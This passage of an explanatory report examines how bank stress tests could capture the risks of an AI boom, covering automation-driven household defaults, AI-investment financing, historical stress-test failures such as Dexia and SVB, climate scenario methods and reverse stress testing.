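| Trading | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| **Total** | **4.16** | **4.14** |
| **Final CET1 ratio** | **11.2%** | **11.2%** |

The final ratios are identical, but the losses come from different customers. Households account for 44 per cent of the losses in the success case and 15 per cent in the disappointment case. A limit on data-centre lending would therefore help in the disappointment case but do almost nothing in the success case. The ratios also match only by coincidence, because of this bank's mix of business. A building society with only mortgages would lose very little in the disappointment shock, and a trading bank with few household customers could come through the success shock easily.

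Interest rates would also move differently. After a disappointment, a central bank would probably have room to cut rates, which helps borrowers. In a success, heavy investment in AI infrastructure could keep rates up, as the Bank of England describes. The Bank also warns that a disappointment could push down the prices of government bonds, because investors currently expect growth from AI to help governments carry their debts. Many recession scenarios instead assume that these bonds gain value as interest rates fall, which cushions the banks that hold them.

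A single test that takes the larger loss from each row would leave the bank's ratio at 9.4 per cent, lower than under either shock alone. It would be less work than running both shocks separately, but it can't replace them because a supervisor couldn't tell from it which kind of bank is vulnerable to which future.

The combination is possible, though. In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, quoted in Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026), Barr pointed out that investors could suffer a large repricing even if AI vastly improves productivity, because the returns may come too late or be too small. For example, competition could make AI so cheap that it replaces many workers and still bankrupts some of the companies that built it. A supervisor who takes that possibility seriously should write it as a third narrative, with its own paths for wages, interest rates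 and bond prices.

### How far the official tests reach

The Federal Reserve runs the best-known annual test of bank capital. Its 2026 scenario, set out in February, is a severe global recession with no particular cause (Federal Reserve, 2026). American unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent. The test covers two years. Banks with large trading operations also face a market shock, and banks with substantial trading or custody business must assume that their largest counterparty defaults during such a shock.

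The Federal Reserve (2026) released stress test results for 32 large banks in June. Loan losses in the test exceeded $708 billion, but the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and every bank stayed above its minimum. Credit cards accounted for roughly $200 billion of the losses, business loans for $160 billion and commercial property for $75 billion.

The results also show how a single assumption can affect several lines of the calculation. Interest rates fell by less in this scenario than in the 2025 one, so the banks gained less on their bonds but earned more interest. The extra interest and the banks' strong recent earnings more than made up for higher loan losses and the smaller bond gains.

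The scenario is harsh enough in several respects to test an AI success shock. Unemployment rises more than in the invented test, and house prices fall by the same amount. The fall in commercial property prices also fits, since companies with fewer office workers need fewer offices. But unemployment and output move together as in an ordinary recession, and a national unemployment rate does not show which occupations lose work. The $708 billion is therefore good evidence that large American banks could absorb heavy loan losses, but much weaker evidence about how many well-paid borrowers would default after automation. The two-year horizon could also miss borrowers who live on their savings before defaulting.

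The Bank of England's July 2026 exercise, described earlier, put the fall in British output at 2.2 points but did not produce a capital ratio for each bank. Its scenario includes a lasting fall in the dollar and a 45 per cent fall in American share prices. A shock that begins in one industry could cause a share-price fall that large because AI companies now make up about half of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. If their shares fell by 70 per cent and all the others by 20 per cent, the index would fall by 45 per cent.

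Barr's speech lists two ways a repricing could slow the American economy. Lower investment would reduce output directly, and people who lost wealth would spend less. If the British estimate is a reasonable guide, a test with only those two channels could leave out the largest one, more expensive corporate credit, which also affects companies that have nothing to do with AI.

The Bank also identifies several ways a disappointment could start, and a stress tester can model a separate path for each. Builders might lack chips or electricity, leaving AI companies unable to supply the services investors have priced in. AI might remain too unreliable or too expensive for most businesses. Lenders might stop financing the construction. These paths could lead to very different losses on data-centre loans even if share prices fell by the same amount. A chip shortage could keep existing data centres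 valuable because computing power would be scarce, whereas weak demand would leave them half empty.

This part of the Bank's analysis leaves out effects on the labour market, which the Bank plans to study separately. Its estimate of 2.2 points covers only the case where AI disappoints, and no official test has yet produced a comparable figure for the case where AI succeeds. In a speech at Yale University, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*, Barr said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, though there were signs of substitution among younger ones, and that dislocations could be large if change came quickly.

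He also noted that labour's share of American national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 per cent. Some of that decline reflects measurement problems, and it began long before today's AI. But it matters for a loss model because most households repay loans from wages. If AI raises profits while wages fall, a model that predicts defaults from total national income will underestimate them.

### Exposures behind the AI boom

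Estimates for a disappointment shock may also be unreliable, because banks may not know how much they have at stake. The Bank of England's July report described a rapid move into riskier borrowing. AI companies made up 1 per cent of a leading index of American high-yield bonds (those of less creditworthy companies) at the end of 2025, but 41 per cent of new issues, excluding refinancing, in the first half of 2026. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025.

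By November the sums were larger. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as quoted by Milliken and Seers. It put the current debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the hyperscalers, the largest builders of AI data centres, at more than $4 trillion, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Barr's speech gives similar Federal Reserve figures for the seven largest AI firms, with over $800 billion of debt by the end of the year and other obligations, including long leases, energy contracts and guarantees, with a maximum value of more than $3 trillion.

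That $3 trillion is the most the firms could have to pay, so a stress test should not count it as a loss. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* explains that firms generally report such obligations without discounting payments far in the future. Many of the obligations are also payments for electricity or computing that the firms will use. A bank mainly needs to know which of its own loans depend on these obligations.

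A small cloud company might borrow 100 to buy AI chips and pledge the chips as security, with a hyperscaler guaranteeing that the chips will sell for at least 70. If the cloud company fails and the chips sell for 30, the guarantor pays the missing 40 and the bank loses 30 per cent of the loan. Without the guarantee, the bank would lose 70 per cent. If 40 per cent of the invented bank's 5bn of data-centre lending defaults, it would lose 0.6bn with such guarantees and 1.4bn without them.

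The guarantee is probably sound today, because most hyperscalers have low debts and high credit ratings. But if AI disappoints, the cloud company would fail, the chips would lose value and the guarantor would become poorer at the same time. Chips also age quickly, though the Bank of England found mixed evidence on how quickly, since shortages have kept demand for older ones high. A tester should therefore reduce the value of the chips along with share prices, and check how many guarantees the same company has given.

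Circular financing creates a similar problem. Hyperscalers and chip makers have invested over $100 billion in AI laboratories and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy or rent chips and computing from their investors. A bank that lends to a chip maker, a cloud company and a data-centre owner may treat them as separate borrowers, although all three depend on the same flow of money. Treating their defaults as independent would greatly underestimate the probability of a large combined loss.

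Barr, however, was less worried about direct losses than about investors who had borrowed to buy shares and might have to sell quickly. A loan-by-loan calculation leaves out this kind of feedback. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly concluded in November that euro area banks' own exposure to a fall in AI assets is not material, but that losses could reach them through investment funds and other non-banks. The autumn's falls in AI shares did little damage elsewhere, but this is only mild evidence of safety. Milliken and Seers put the decline in major indices at around 4 to 6 per cent over three months, a small fraction of the fall in the Bank's scenario.

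### From the ratio to a response

If the invented bank ends the test at 6.6 per cent, it is 0.4bn short of the 7 per cent standard, and the supervisor could order it to raise that amount, whereas at 11.2 per cent it needs no more capital. The choice depends largely on default rates that nobody has observed, so a bank could reasonably contest the order. The supervisor would have a stronger case if it first obtained the missing records of borrowers' occupations and data-centre loans, then repeated the calculation.

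The Federal Reserve is similarly cautious about models, even for ordinary recessions. It decided to keep every bank's existing capital requirement until 2027, regardless of the 2026 stress test results, so that it can first take account of public comments on its loss models.

In Britain, the choice of shock could affect the Bank of England's plans, announced in November, to reduce capital requirements for more domestically focused lenders. These lenders probably own few AI bonds and many mortgages, so a disappointment test would tend to make them look safe, while a success test would cover their main business. The Bank judges that British households' finances are resilient, with debts below their level before the last financial crisis. This is reassuring about borrowers who keep their present incomes, but a success shock would threaten those incomes.

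## What bank and climate stress tests have caught and missed

Regulators have run stress tests like the one on the invented bank for more than twenty years, and climate versions since about 2019. The best-known success depended partly on public money, and some institutions collapsed within months of a reassuring test result.

### The American test of 2009

By early 2009, investors no longer trusted the capital ratios that American banks reported, because those ratios had looked healthy just before the crisis. The Federal Reserve and other regulators therefore tested the 19 largest bank groups, which held about two-thirds of the industry's assets. They estimated each bank's losses and income over two years in a recession worse than most forecasters expected, then calculated how much capital the bank would need to end that period above a set minimum.

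The losses came to about $600 billion. In May the regulators announced that ten of the banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America. The ten banks had six months to raise it. Nine did so without new public money, and GMAC, a car lender, had to go back to the Treasury.

The Treasury had promised beforehand to buy shares in any of the 19 banks that could not raise the money privately. Without that promise, the news that Bank of America was $34 billion short might have started a run on it. Instead, investors could expect the bank to survive, and the main question was who would own the new shares. The regulators could also risk reporting large shortfalls because they had a way to fill them.

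The test itself gave investors new information. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. When the results came out, share prices responded to the part of each shortfall that investors had not expected.

Europe provides a rough comparison. In July 2010 its supervisors tested 91 banks and found only seven short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the cost of supporting the country's banks forced its government to accept an international rescue. No common European fund backed the test, so a national government would have had to cover any large shortfall its supervisor found. The European scenario was also milder than the American one, so the difference in results does not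 show how much the American backing mattered.

The American regulators were also lucky with the economy. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, slightly above the 8.9 per cent in their scenario, but 9.6 per cent in 2010, below the 10.3 per cent they had assumed. If the recession had been much deeper, their $75 billion figure might have looked far too low.

### What the tests of failed institutions left out

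Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy American mortgages and guarantee them for investors, faced a stress test well before the large banks did. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), calculated how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of mortgage defaults and large changes in interest rates. Both were still passing the test in 2008. The government took control of them that September, and the Treasury eventually put more than $187 billion into them.

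*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) identifies two main errors in the calculation. OFHEO never re-estimated its model of mortgage defaults while the rule was in force, even though lenders had begun making many more loans with small down payments or little proof of income. It also assumed too mild a path for house prices, based on a regional slump in the 1980s. Each error led OFHEO to greatly underestimate losses.

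Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, failed for a different reason. In the European test of July 2011, its capital ratio was still 10.4 per cent after the simulated shock, more than twice the pass mark of 5 per cent. By October, Belgium had agreed to buy the bank's Belgian business for €4 billion, and three governments had offered to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

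Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing. When the euro crisis worsened, other institutions refused to renew their lending. Falling interest rates also forced Dexia to post more cash collateral on its hedges against rising rates. The test allowed for more expensive funding but not for lenders refusing to lend. It also did not apply market prices to the government bonds that banks intended to keep, which were most of the government bonds they held. Dexia's high capital ratio after the simulated shock was therefore little evidence of whether it could pay its creditors the following week.

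The Federal Reserve had never stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) before the bank collapsed in March 2023, though the collapse is often cited as a failure of the Fed's stress test. SVB had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024. It is harder to say whether a test would have caught the problem.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had taken deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rise, a bond's price falls by roughly the rate increase multiplied by the bond's duration, which measures how many years its holder waits for payment. With a duration of five years, $100 billion of bonds would lose about $15 billion if rates rose by three percentage points and gain about $5 billion if they fell by one. At the end of 2022, SVB had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds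 it planned to hold to maturity. After it announced a loss on the sale of other bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

The Federal Reserve's scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were recessions in which long-term interest rates fell, so SVB's bonds would have gained value in both. The Fed was already raising rates sharply when it published the 2023 scenario. A supervisor who wants to test both rising and falling rates needs at least two scenarios. Even a scenario with rising rates would not have been enough on its own, because the capital rules let SVB ignore losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity.

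Countries still differ in the interest rates they test banks against. The Bank of England's 2025 test included higher global interest rates, according to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*, whereas the American test that 32 banks passed in June 2026 again assumed that rates would fall. Regulators still disagree about what SVB's collapse showed. *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Must Focus On Material Risks* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thinks flawed assessments of the collapse led regulators to do less valuable work.

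### Why tests run in good times reassure

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) wrote in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* that, to their knowledge, no stress test of a whole financial system had identified the weaknesses behind the 2007–2009 crisis in advance. In August 2008, for example, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three main banks failed that October.

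Their explanation is that the financial system looks strongest just when it is most vulnerable. In a boom, few borrowers default, markets are calm, and high asset prices make debts look small. Suppose a property company has debts of 60 and buildings that would sell for 100. Its equity is 40 per cent of its assets. If the buildings lose 30 per cent of their value, equity falls to 10 on assets of 70, or 14 per cent. A stress tester who knows only the boom years might never consider a fall larger than 10 per cent, which would leave equity at 33 per cent.

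Loss models make this worse, because analysts usually fit them to years in which small shocks had small effects. In a crisis, banks sell the same assets and stop lending to one another, so losses grow out of proportion to the initial shock. Scenario writers may also hesitate to propose a severe shock when everyone around them is optimistic. Borio and colleagues concluded that stress tests are poor early-warning devices in calm periods and can give policymakers a false sense of security. They thought the tests worked better during a crisis, when the problem is already evident and the authorities want to know how much capital banks need to add.

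One reply is that the tests introduced after 2009 use far harsher scenarios. Large American banks stayed sound in 2020 even though unemployment approached 15 per cent in April, well above the 10 per cent in that year's stress scenario. But the government spent trillions of dollars supporting households and firms, so 2020 is weak evidence of how the banks would have coped without that support.

The argument applies uncomfortably well to AI, because high share prices make AI companies' debts look modest and few of their loans have gone bad. Passing a test under those conditions can also affect how much capital banks keep. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that large American banks' dividends and share buybacks after the 2026 test broke the record set in 2019. Those payouts were not necessarily too large, but the money can no longer absorb losses if the scenario left out something important.

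### Whether to publish the test

The argument for publishing a supervisor's loss models is strongest when the results set capital requirements. If a bank must hold an extra $5 billion of capital because of a secret equation, it has good reason to ask how the equation works. Publication may also help outsiders find errors that the supervisor's staff have missed, and it lets Parliament or Congress see what standard the supervisor applies.

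The drawback of publishing a stress-test model is that banks can adapt their business to it. Suppose the model assumes losses of 3 per cent on loans to data-centre builders, while a bank's own analysts expect 9 per cent. Both expect 5 per cent on ordinary business loans. If the bank moves 10bn from ordinary firms to data centres, its losses on that money in the test fall from 0.5bn to 0.3bn, but its own estimate rises from 0.5bn to 0.9bn. The bank's capital requirement falls even though its risk has grown. If many banks make the same move, they are all exposed to the same error in the model.

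American banks had complained for years that the Federal Reserve's test was subjective, and their lobby groups sued in December 2024. Hintze (2026) says the complaint was that opaque models led to volatile results. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and to ask for comments each year on its scenarios and any important changes to the models.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the plan. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) set out ten objections. He expected banks to shift towards assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to adopt hedges that reduce losses in the test but that they could not maintain in a real crisis. He also predicted a "one-way ratchet", because banks will object to assumptions that raise their requirements but not to those that are too generous. Banks might then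 neglect their own risk models and copy the official ones, which Barr called a "model monoculture".

Barr was also concerned about the changes to the models. In the 2024 and 2025 tests, the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected a new model of bank income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic.

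OFHEO's experience supports one of his objections. The agency had to publish its model as a formal rule, and the model stayed the same while the mortgage market changed. But secrecy does not guarantee a better test. The Federal Reserve's models were still largely secret in 2023, yet its scenario left out the risk of rising interest rates.

### The reform of September 2026

The Federal Reserve's board approved the reform on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* lists these main changes:

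- The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.
- Banks with large trading operations face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the one that costs a bank more determines its result.
- From 2028, a bank's capital requirement depends on the average of its last two test results.

The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their total. Bowman argued beforehand that they would "finally close the book on an opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). She also wants examiners to compare the official results privately with banks' own stress tests, which could partly counter the monoculture Barr fears. Bank lobby groups say publication will make the test more accurate and help banks plan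 their capital.

Barr cast the only vote against the rules, saying they would significantly weaken the test and leave the Federal Reserve relying on one that lacks credibility. He thought the stagnation he had predicted was already visible in February, when the board froze capital requirements until 2027. In his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he objected that the frozen requirements no longer reflected the banks' current risks.

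The two market shocks are an improvement because a trading portfolio that gains from one may lose from the other. They would not have helped with a bank like SVB, which held its bonds outside a trading portfolio. Averaging has a clearer drawback, which is that a newly discovered weakness takes longer to count in full. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in one test and by 5 in the next, the average is 4, so only half of the increase counts until a third test shows a similar fall. Averaging also protects a bank from a jump in its requirement caused by a quirk in one year's scenario.

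Consultation also takes time. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve proposed scenarios in October, finalised them in February and published results in June. If its staff noticed in November 2027 that banks had found a new way to finance AI companies, they would be too late to include it in the scenarios proposed that autumn. The risk might not enter the test until 2029, and would count in full only in 2030. That delay may be tolerable for mortgages or credit cards, but AI companies' borrowing has changed much faster.

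Barr instead proposed in 2025 that supervisors stop using the test to set capital requirements directly. He argued, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025), that supervisors could then keep changing scenarios and models without automatically rewarding banks for adapting to them. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, made a similar argument about the final rules, according to 鲍. He wants a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and making banks correct them. The drawback is that supervisors would need to persuade or order each bank to act, and banks could lobby them more easily than they could influence a formula.

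For AI, the best compromise is probably to keep using the published test to set capital and run a separate exploratory exercise for new risks. The Federal Reserve has added exploratory scenarios to its test, and the Bank of England has run them since 2017. Neither uses these scenarios to set an individual bank's capital, so both can change the assumptions freely.

### Climate scenarios

Climate change is the closest precedent for a test with a long horizon and no past data. The Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, explains in its *Introduction for Supervisors to Scenarios and Stress Tests of Climate Change Risks* (2023) that insurers' catastrophe models can seriously underestimate losses in a warmer climate because they are usually calibrated to past storms and floods. Losses can also move between institutions. If insurers stop covering houses on a vulnerable coast, the banks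 that hold the mortgages bear more of the damage.

The Bank of England began with a simple exercise for insurers in 2019. It gave them price changes for shares in fuel producers and power companies under three scenarios: an orderly transition to clean energy, a disorderly one, and no transition. It then asked what their investments would be worth. Using the same price changes for every insurer makes them easy to compare, but the Toronto Centre notes that the size of such shocks can be arbitrary.

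The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, began publishing shared scenarios in 2020 to give climate stress tests a firmer basis. Energy models turn assumptions about policy and technology into paths for emissions and carbon prices, and a climate model turns the emissions into temperatures. A *damage function* then estimates how much output the world loses at each temperature, and an economic model estimates the effects on interest rates and prices across countries. Banks and insurers use the resulting paths to calculate their own losses.

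In 2021 the Bank of England drew on these scenarios to test the largest British banks and insurers. The test covered thirty years and three futures: early action on emissions, late action, and no additional action, in which temperatures reach 3.3 degrees above pre-industrial levels. The Bank told firms to assume their balance sheets would stay as they were at the end of 2020, although few of the loans on them would still exist by 2050. It treated the exercise as exploratory and did not use it to set capital requirements.

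The results, published in May 2022, suggested that climate risks would reduce annual profits by around 10 to 15 per cent on average. Banks and insurers could apparently bear that, but the loss looks milder because it is spread over thirty years. At the midpoint of 12.5 per cent, it adds up to 3.75 years of profit. If the same loss arrived within two years, it would use up all the profit from those years and take another 1.75 years' worth out of capital.

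Firms' planned responses were more worrying than the average loss. Many wanted to reduce lending or insurance where climate risks were high, which could protect each firm but leave households without cover and companies without money to cut their emissions. The exercise also exposed gaps in firms' data. Similarly, the ECB's 2022 climate stress test found that about 60 per cent of banks had no framework for such tests. These findings are useful because a supervisor can order firms to collect better data even when it does not trust the loss estimates.

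### A damage estimate that did not last

Critics thought the estimated losses were implausibly small, and blamed the damage functions. A well-known one comes from the 2016 version of DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus:

*share of output lost = 0.00236 × (warming in °C)²*

Under one climate damage function, the loss is 2.1 per cent of output at 3 degrees of warming and only 8.5 per cent at 6 degrees. Six degrees is roughly the temperature difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate. NGFS scenarios used other functions, but their early editions also left out many possible harms, such as sea-level rise, mass migration and tipping points (thresholds beyond which parts of the climate change abruptly). *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, warned that financial firms were publishing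 mild results for a very hot world without understanding what their models omitted.

In April 2024 Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published a much higher estimate in *Nature*. *The economic commitment of climate change* compared weather with economic output in more than 1,600 regions over forty years. It projected that by mid-century, climate change would leave average incomes 19 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, largely regardless of emissions in the meantime. The NGFS used the study for its November 2024 scenarios, in which losses from physical damage by 2050 were up to four times as large as in the previous edition.

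Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang showed in 2025 that faulty economic data for Uzbekistan had distorted the study's estimates. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 per cent. A separate critique was that Kotz and colleagues had understated the uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. They retracted the paper in December 2025. Their revised estimate of the mid-century loss was 17 per cent, close to the original, but the likely range had widened from 11–29 to 6–31 per cent.

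The retraction shows the danger of putting a single new estimate into scenarios that supervisors around the world share, not that climate damage will be small. When ten central banks use the same damage function, their results agree even if the function is wrong, and the agreement may look like confirmation. If each bank chose its own function, one faulty study would affect only some of them.

Supervisors can reduce this risk by running the same scenario with several damage functions and publishing the range. They still need severe scenarios while researchers disagree. In October 2026 the British Chancellor asked the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to use sufficiently severe scenarios and suitable time horizons in its work on climate risks, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026). In the same letter, the Chancellor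 asked the committee to consider risks from frontier AI and the financing of AI investment.

### Applying the record to AI

Dexia and SVB failed because they ran short of cash, so an AI stress test should examine funding as well as capital. SVB's depositors were mostly technology companies, many of which were already drawing down their deposits because investors had stopped funding them. A bank that serves AI start-ups could face the same problem if AI valuations fell. Its loans to the start-ups would go bad just as they withdrew their deposits to pay staff.

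SVB's bond losses are also a reason to run the success and disappointment shocks separately, since interest rates could stay high in one and fall in the other. OFHEO's failure suggests that supervisors should re-estimate the default model whenever the borrowers change, as they would if automation displaced well-paid workers.

A supervisor who plans to publish AI stress test results for each bank should first decide how a bank with a large shortfall would get capital. Otherwise officials may be tempted to choose a scenario that every bank can pass.

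The climate method is harder to transfer. Scientists disagree about how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but they agree on the physics and can put a range on the answer. For AI, nobody can reliably predict how much computing power a system would need to do an accountant's job, or how much unemployment would follow if it could. An AI version of the NGFS could still be useful if its members agreed on definitions, such as what counts as an AI-exposed borrower, and on the data that banks should report. A shared estimate of job losses would be premature, and supervisors who want one should use at least two rival models.

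The shorter horizon makes it more reasonable to assume a fixed balance sheet, but it gives banks fewer years of profit to absorb the losses.

Supervisors can also check AI scenarios sooner than climate scenarios. A supervisor who writes an AI scenario for 2029 can compare its figures for 2027 with what happened and correct them, but nobody can yet check a climate scenario's estimate of damage in 2050. Early evidence is useful only if the supervisor is free to change the test quickly, which is another reason to keep exploratory AI exercises outside the procedure for setting capital.

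Finance also affects AI much faster than it affects the climate. A bank that refuses to lend to a coal-fired power station barely changes the temperature over the period a stress test covers, but if lenders stop financing data centres, AI developers may run short of computing power within a year or two. Supervisors who combine a collapse in AI finance with rapid automation in one scenario therefore have to explain where the computing power comes from. New owners might buy the existing data centres cheaply and keep them running, much as buyers did with fibre-optic networks after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s.

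## Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

The Federal Reserve's scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that long-term interest rates would fall, so they could not show which banks rising rates would ruin. Every hand-picked scenario is limited in this way to the dangers someone thought to include. A supervisor can instead start from a failure and look for what would cause it, either through discussion or by running a computer model thousands of times.

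### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test has four steps: define failure, work back to its possible causes, judge how plausible they are, and act on the plausible ones. A small example was the earlier calculation of how many mortgages would have to default before the invented bank failed.

A bank can also fail with plenty of capital, as Dexia did, so the first step should cover more than the capital ratio. Suppose the invented bank's managers define failure as being unable to pay depositors who ask for their money. The bank has 15bn in cash and assets it can sell within a day. AI start-ups and their investors have deposited 10bn, and other customers have deposited 70bn.

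The bank fails if withdrawals exceed 15bn. If the start-ups and their investors take out everything, the bank fails once the other customers withdraw more than 5bn, about 7 per cent of their deposits. The managers then ask what could make both groups withdraw on the same day. One answer is the collapse in AI valuations described earlier, which would drain the start-ups' deposits and could frighten the other customers. In response, the managers could hold more cash or accept fewer deposits from a single industry.

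Regulators in Britain and the European Union require individual institutions to run reverse stress tests, according to *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (2017). In 2026 the ECB ran one at 110 banks at once. Each bank had to write a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points, according to *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). That is somewhat more than the typical fall in past European crises, but most banks would survive it. For example, a bank that started at 14 per cent would still have 11 per cent. The exercise therefore tested whether banks could trace a large loss to its causes, which is easier than finding what would make them fail.

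Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the 3 points. This can mean that a bank is safe or that its model barely responds to worse conditions, and the ECB was concerned about the second possibility. Several banks projected hardly any strain on their cash position despite the heavy loss of capital. Many also had optimistic recovery plans. For example, 40 per cent planned to sell loans or other assets, which is difficult when other banks are trying to do the same. The ECB will follow up the weaknesses with each bank, and serious ones could lead to a higher capital requirement.

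People who work back from a failure still have to think of its causes, and they probably think of current worries first. About a quarter of the banks chose a conflict in the Middle East, and many others chose the war in Ukraine, trade disputes between China and the United States, or Taiwan. A bank that was more vulnerable to something else might not have discovered that weakness.

### The worst case within a set distance

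A computer can search for causes of failure that nobody has suggested. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes that testers first set a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, then search all scenarios within that limit for the one with the largest loss.

They measure implausibility by the Mahalanobis distance. This is roughly the number of standard deviations between a scenario and what the tester expects, adjusted for how the factors usually move together:

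*distance = √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)]*

Here *r* lists the values of the factors in the scenario, such as output and interest rates, and *μ* lists their expected values. The covariance matrix *C* records how much each factor varies and how closely it moves with the others. Testers estimate *C* from past data.

Earlier versions of the method limited the search by probability, for instance to the region that contains 95 per cent of outcomes. Breuer's *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* showed that the worst loss then grows when a tester adds factors that don't affect the portfolio. Limiting the search by distance avoids this problem.

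Breuer and colleagues tried the search on 100 Swiss franc loans worth €1 million in total. The bank expected a profit of about €16,000. A hand-picked scenario in which output fell by 3 per cent lay 5.42 standard deviations from the expected outcome, but reduced the profit only to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that the rules required for the loans. The main danger was a stronger franc, which increased what the borrowers owed in euros and drove many of them into default.

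When the same borrowers had loans in euros, the hand-picked recession reduced the profit to €14,249 and the worst case to €13,291. So the hand-picked scenario was nearly as severe as the worst case for the euro loans, but almost useless for the other portfolio.

For franc loans to borrowers with better credit ratings, the worst case changed direction as the limit widened. With limits of up to 4 standard deviations, it was a weaker franc, because the bank's profit margin in francs was then worth less in euros. At 6 standard deviations, it was a much stronger franc. A bank that had examined only moderate moves would have protected itself against a weaker franc and missed the danger of a much stronger one.

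Testers can also start from a failure and search for scenarios that would cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) sets the CET1 ratio that counts as failure and looks for the most plausible scenario that would push a bank to or below it. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* applies a worst-case search to 44 European banks at once. When links between the banks amplified losses more strongly, the worst-case shocks were smaller and initially hit fewer banks. A supervisor who tests only large, general shocks could miss failures that begin this way.

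All of these searches judge plausibility from past data, which can be a poor guide. In one of Breuer and colleagues' worst cases, the euro fell 22 per cent in a year to 1.19 francs, 5.7 standard deviations below the expected rate of about 1.53 implied by their figures. Under a normal distribution, which they did not assume, a fall that large would happen about once in 200 million years. Yet the euro fell from about 1.38 francs in early August 2010 to little more than 1 franc a year later.

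Advanced AI could also change how factors move together. Suppose unemployment and output have had a correlation of −0.8, so that one usually rises when the other falls. An ordinary recession, with unemployment two standard deviations above its expected value and output two below, has a distance of 2.1. If both are two standard deviations above their expected values, the distance is 6.3. A search with a limit of 5 would include the recession but exclude Take-Off, the British scenario in which unemployment rises during a boom. If automation removed this correlation, the correct distance for Take-Off would be only 2.8, but the tester could not learn that from past data.

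*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) tries to define plausibility specifically for stressed conditions, using the mathematics of rare events. This may improve on measuring plausibility by a distance that testers estimate mostly from data on ordinary years. The method still needs a probability model of the factors, which supervisors lack for advanced AI.

### Trying many combinations

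In *exploratory modelling*, analysts choose a range for each uncertain assumption, run a model with many combinations of values from those ranges, and mark the runs in which the plan fails. They do not try to measure plausibility. In *scenario discovery*, they then look for a simple description of the conditions the failures share. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes the aim as helping decision-makers hedge against those conditions and make their policies more robust.

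The invented bank's success shock has five uncertain inputs, each with a mild and a harsh value, which gives 32 combinations. The capital ratio falls below 7 per cent only when all five values are harsh. If the supervisor sets the standard at 8 per cent instead, five combinations fail, and mortgage defaults are at 12 per cent in all five.

Changing one input at a time would not have revealed this. On their own, higher mortgage defaults and higher defaults on unsecured loans each reduced the ratio to 10.1 per cent, so they looked equally dangerous. Of the two, only the extra mortgage defaults are necessary for the bank's ratio to fall below 8 per cent, and each one costs the bank more when house prices fall further.

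Ten inputs with five values each give nearly 10 million combinations, so analysts take a sample. They often use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into as many equal slices as there are runs and draws one value from every slice. Even a modest number of runs then covers each range evenly.

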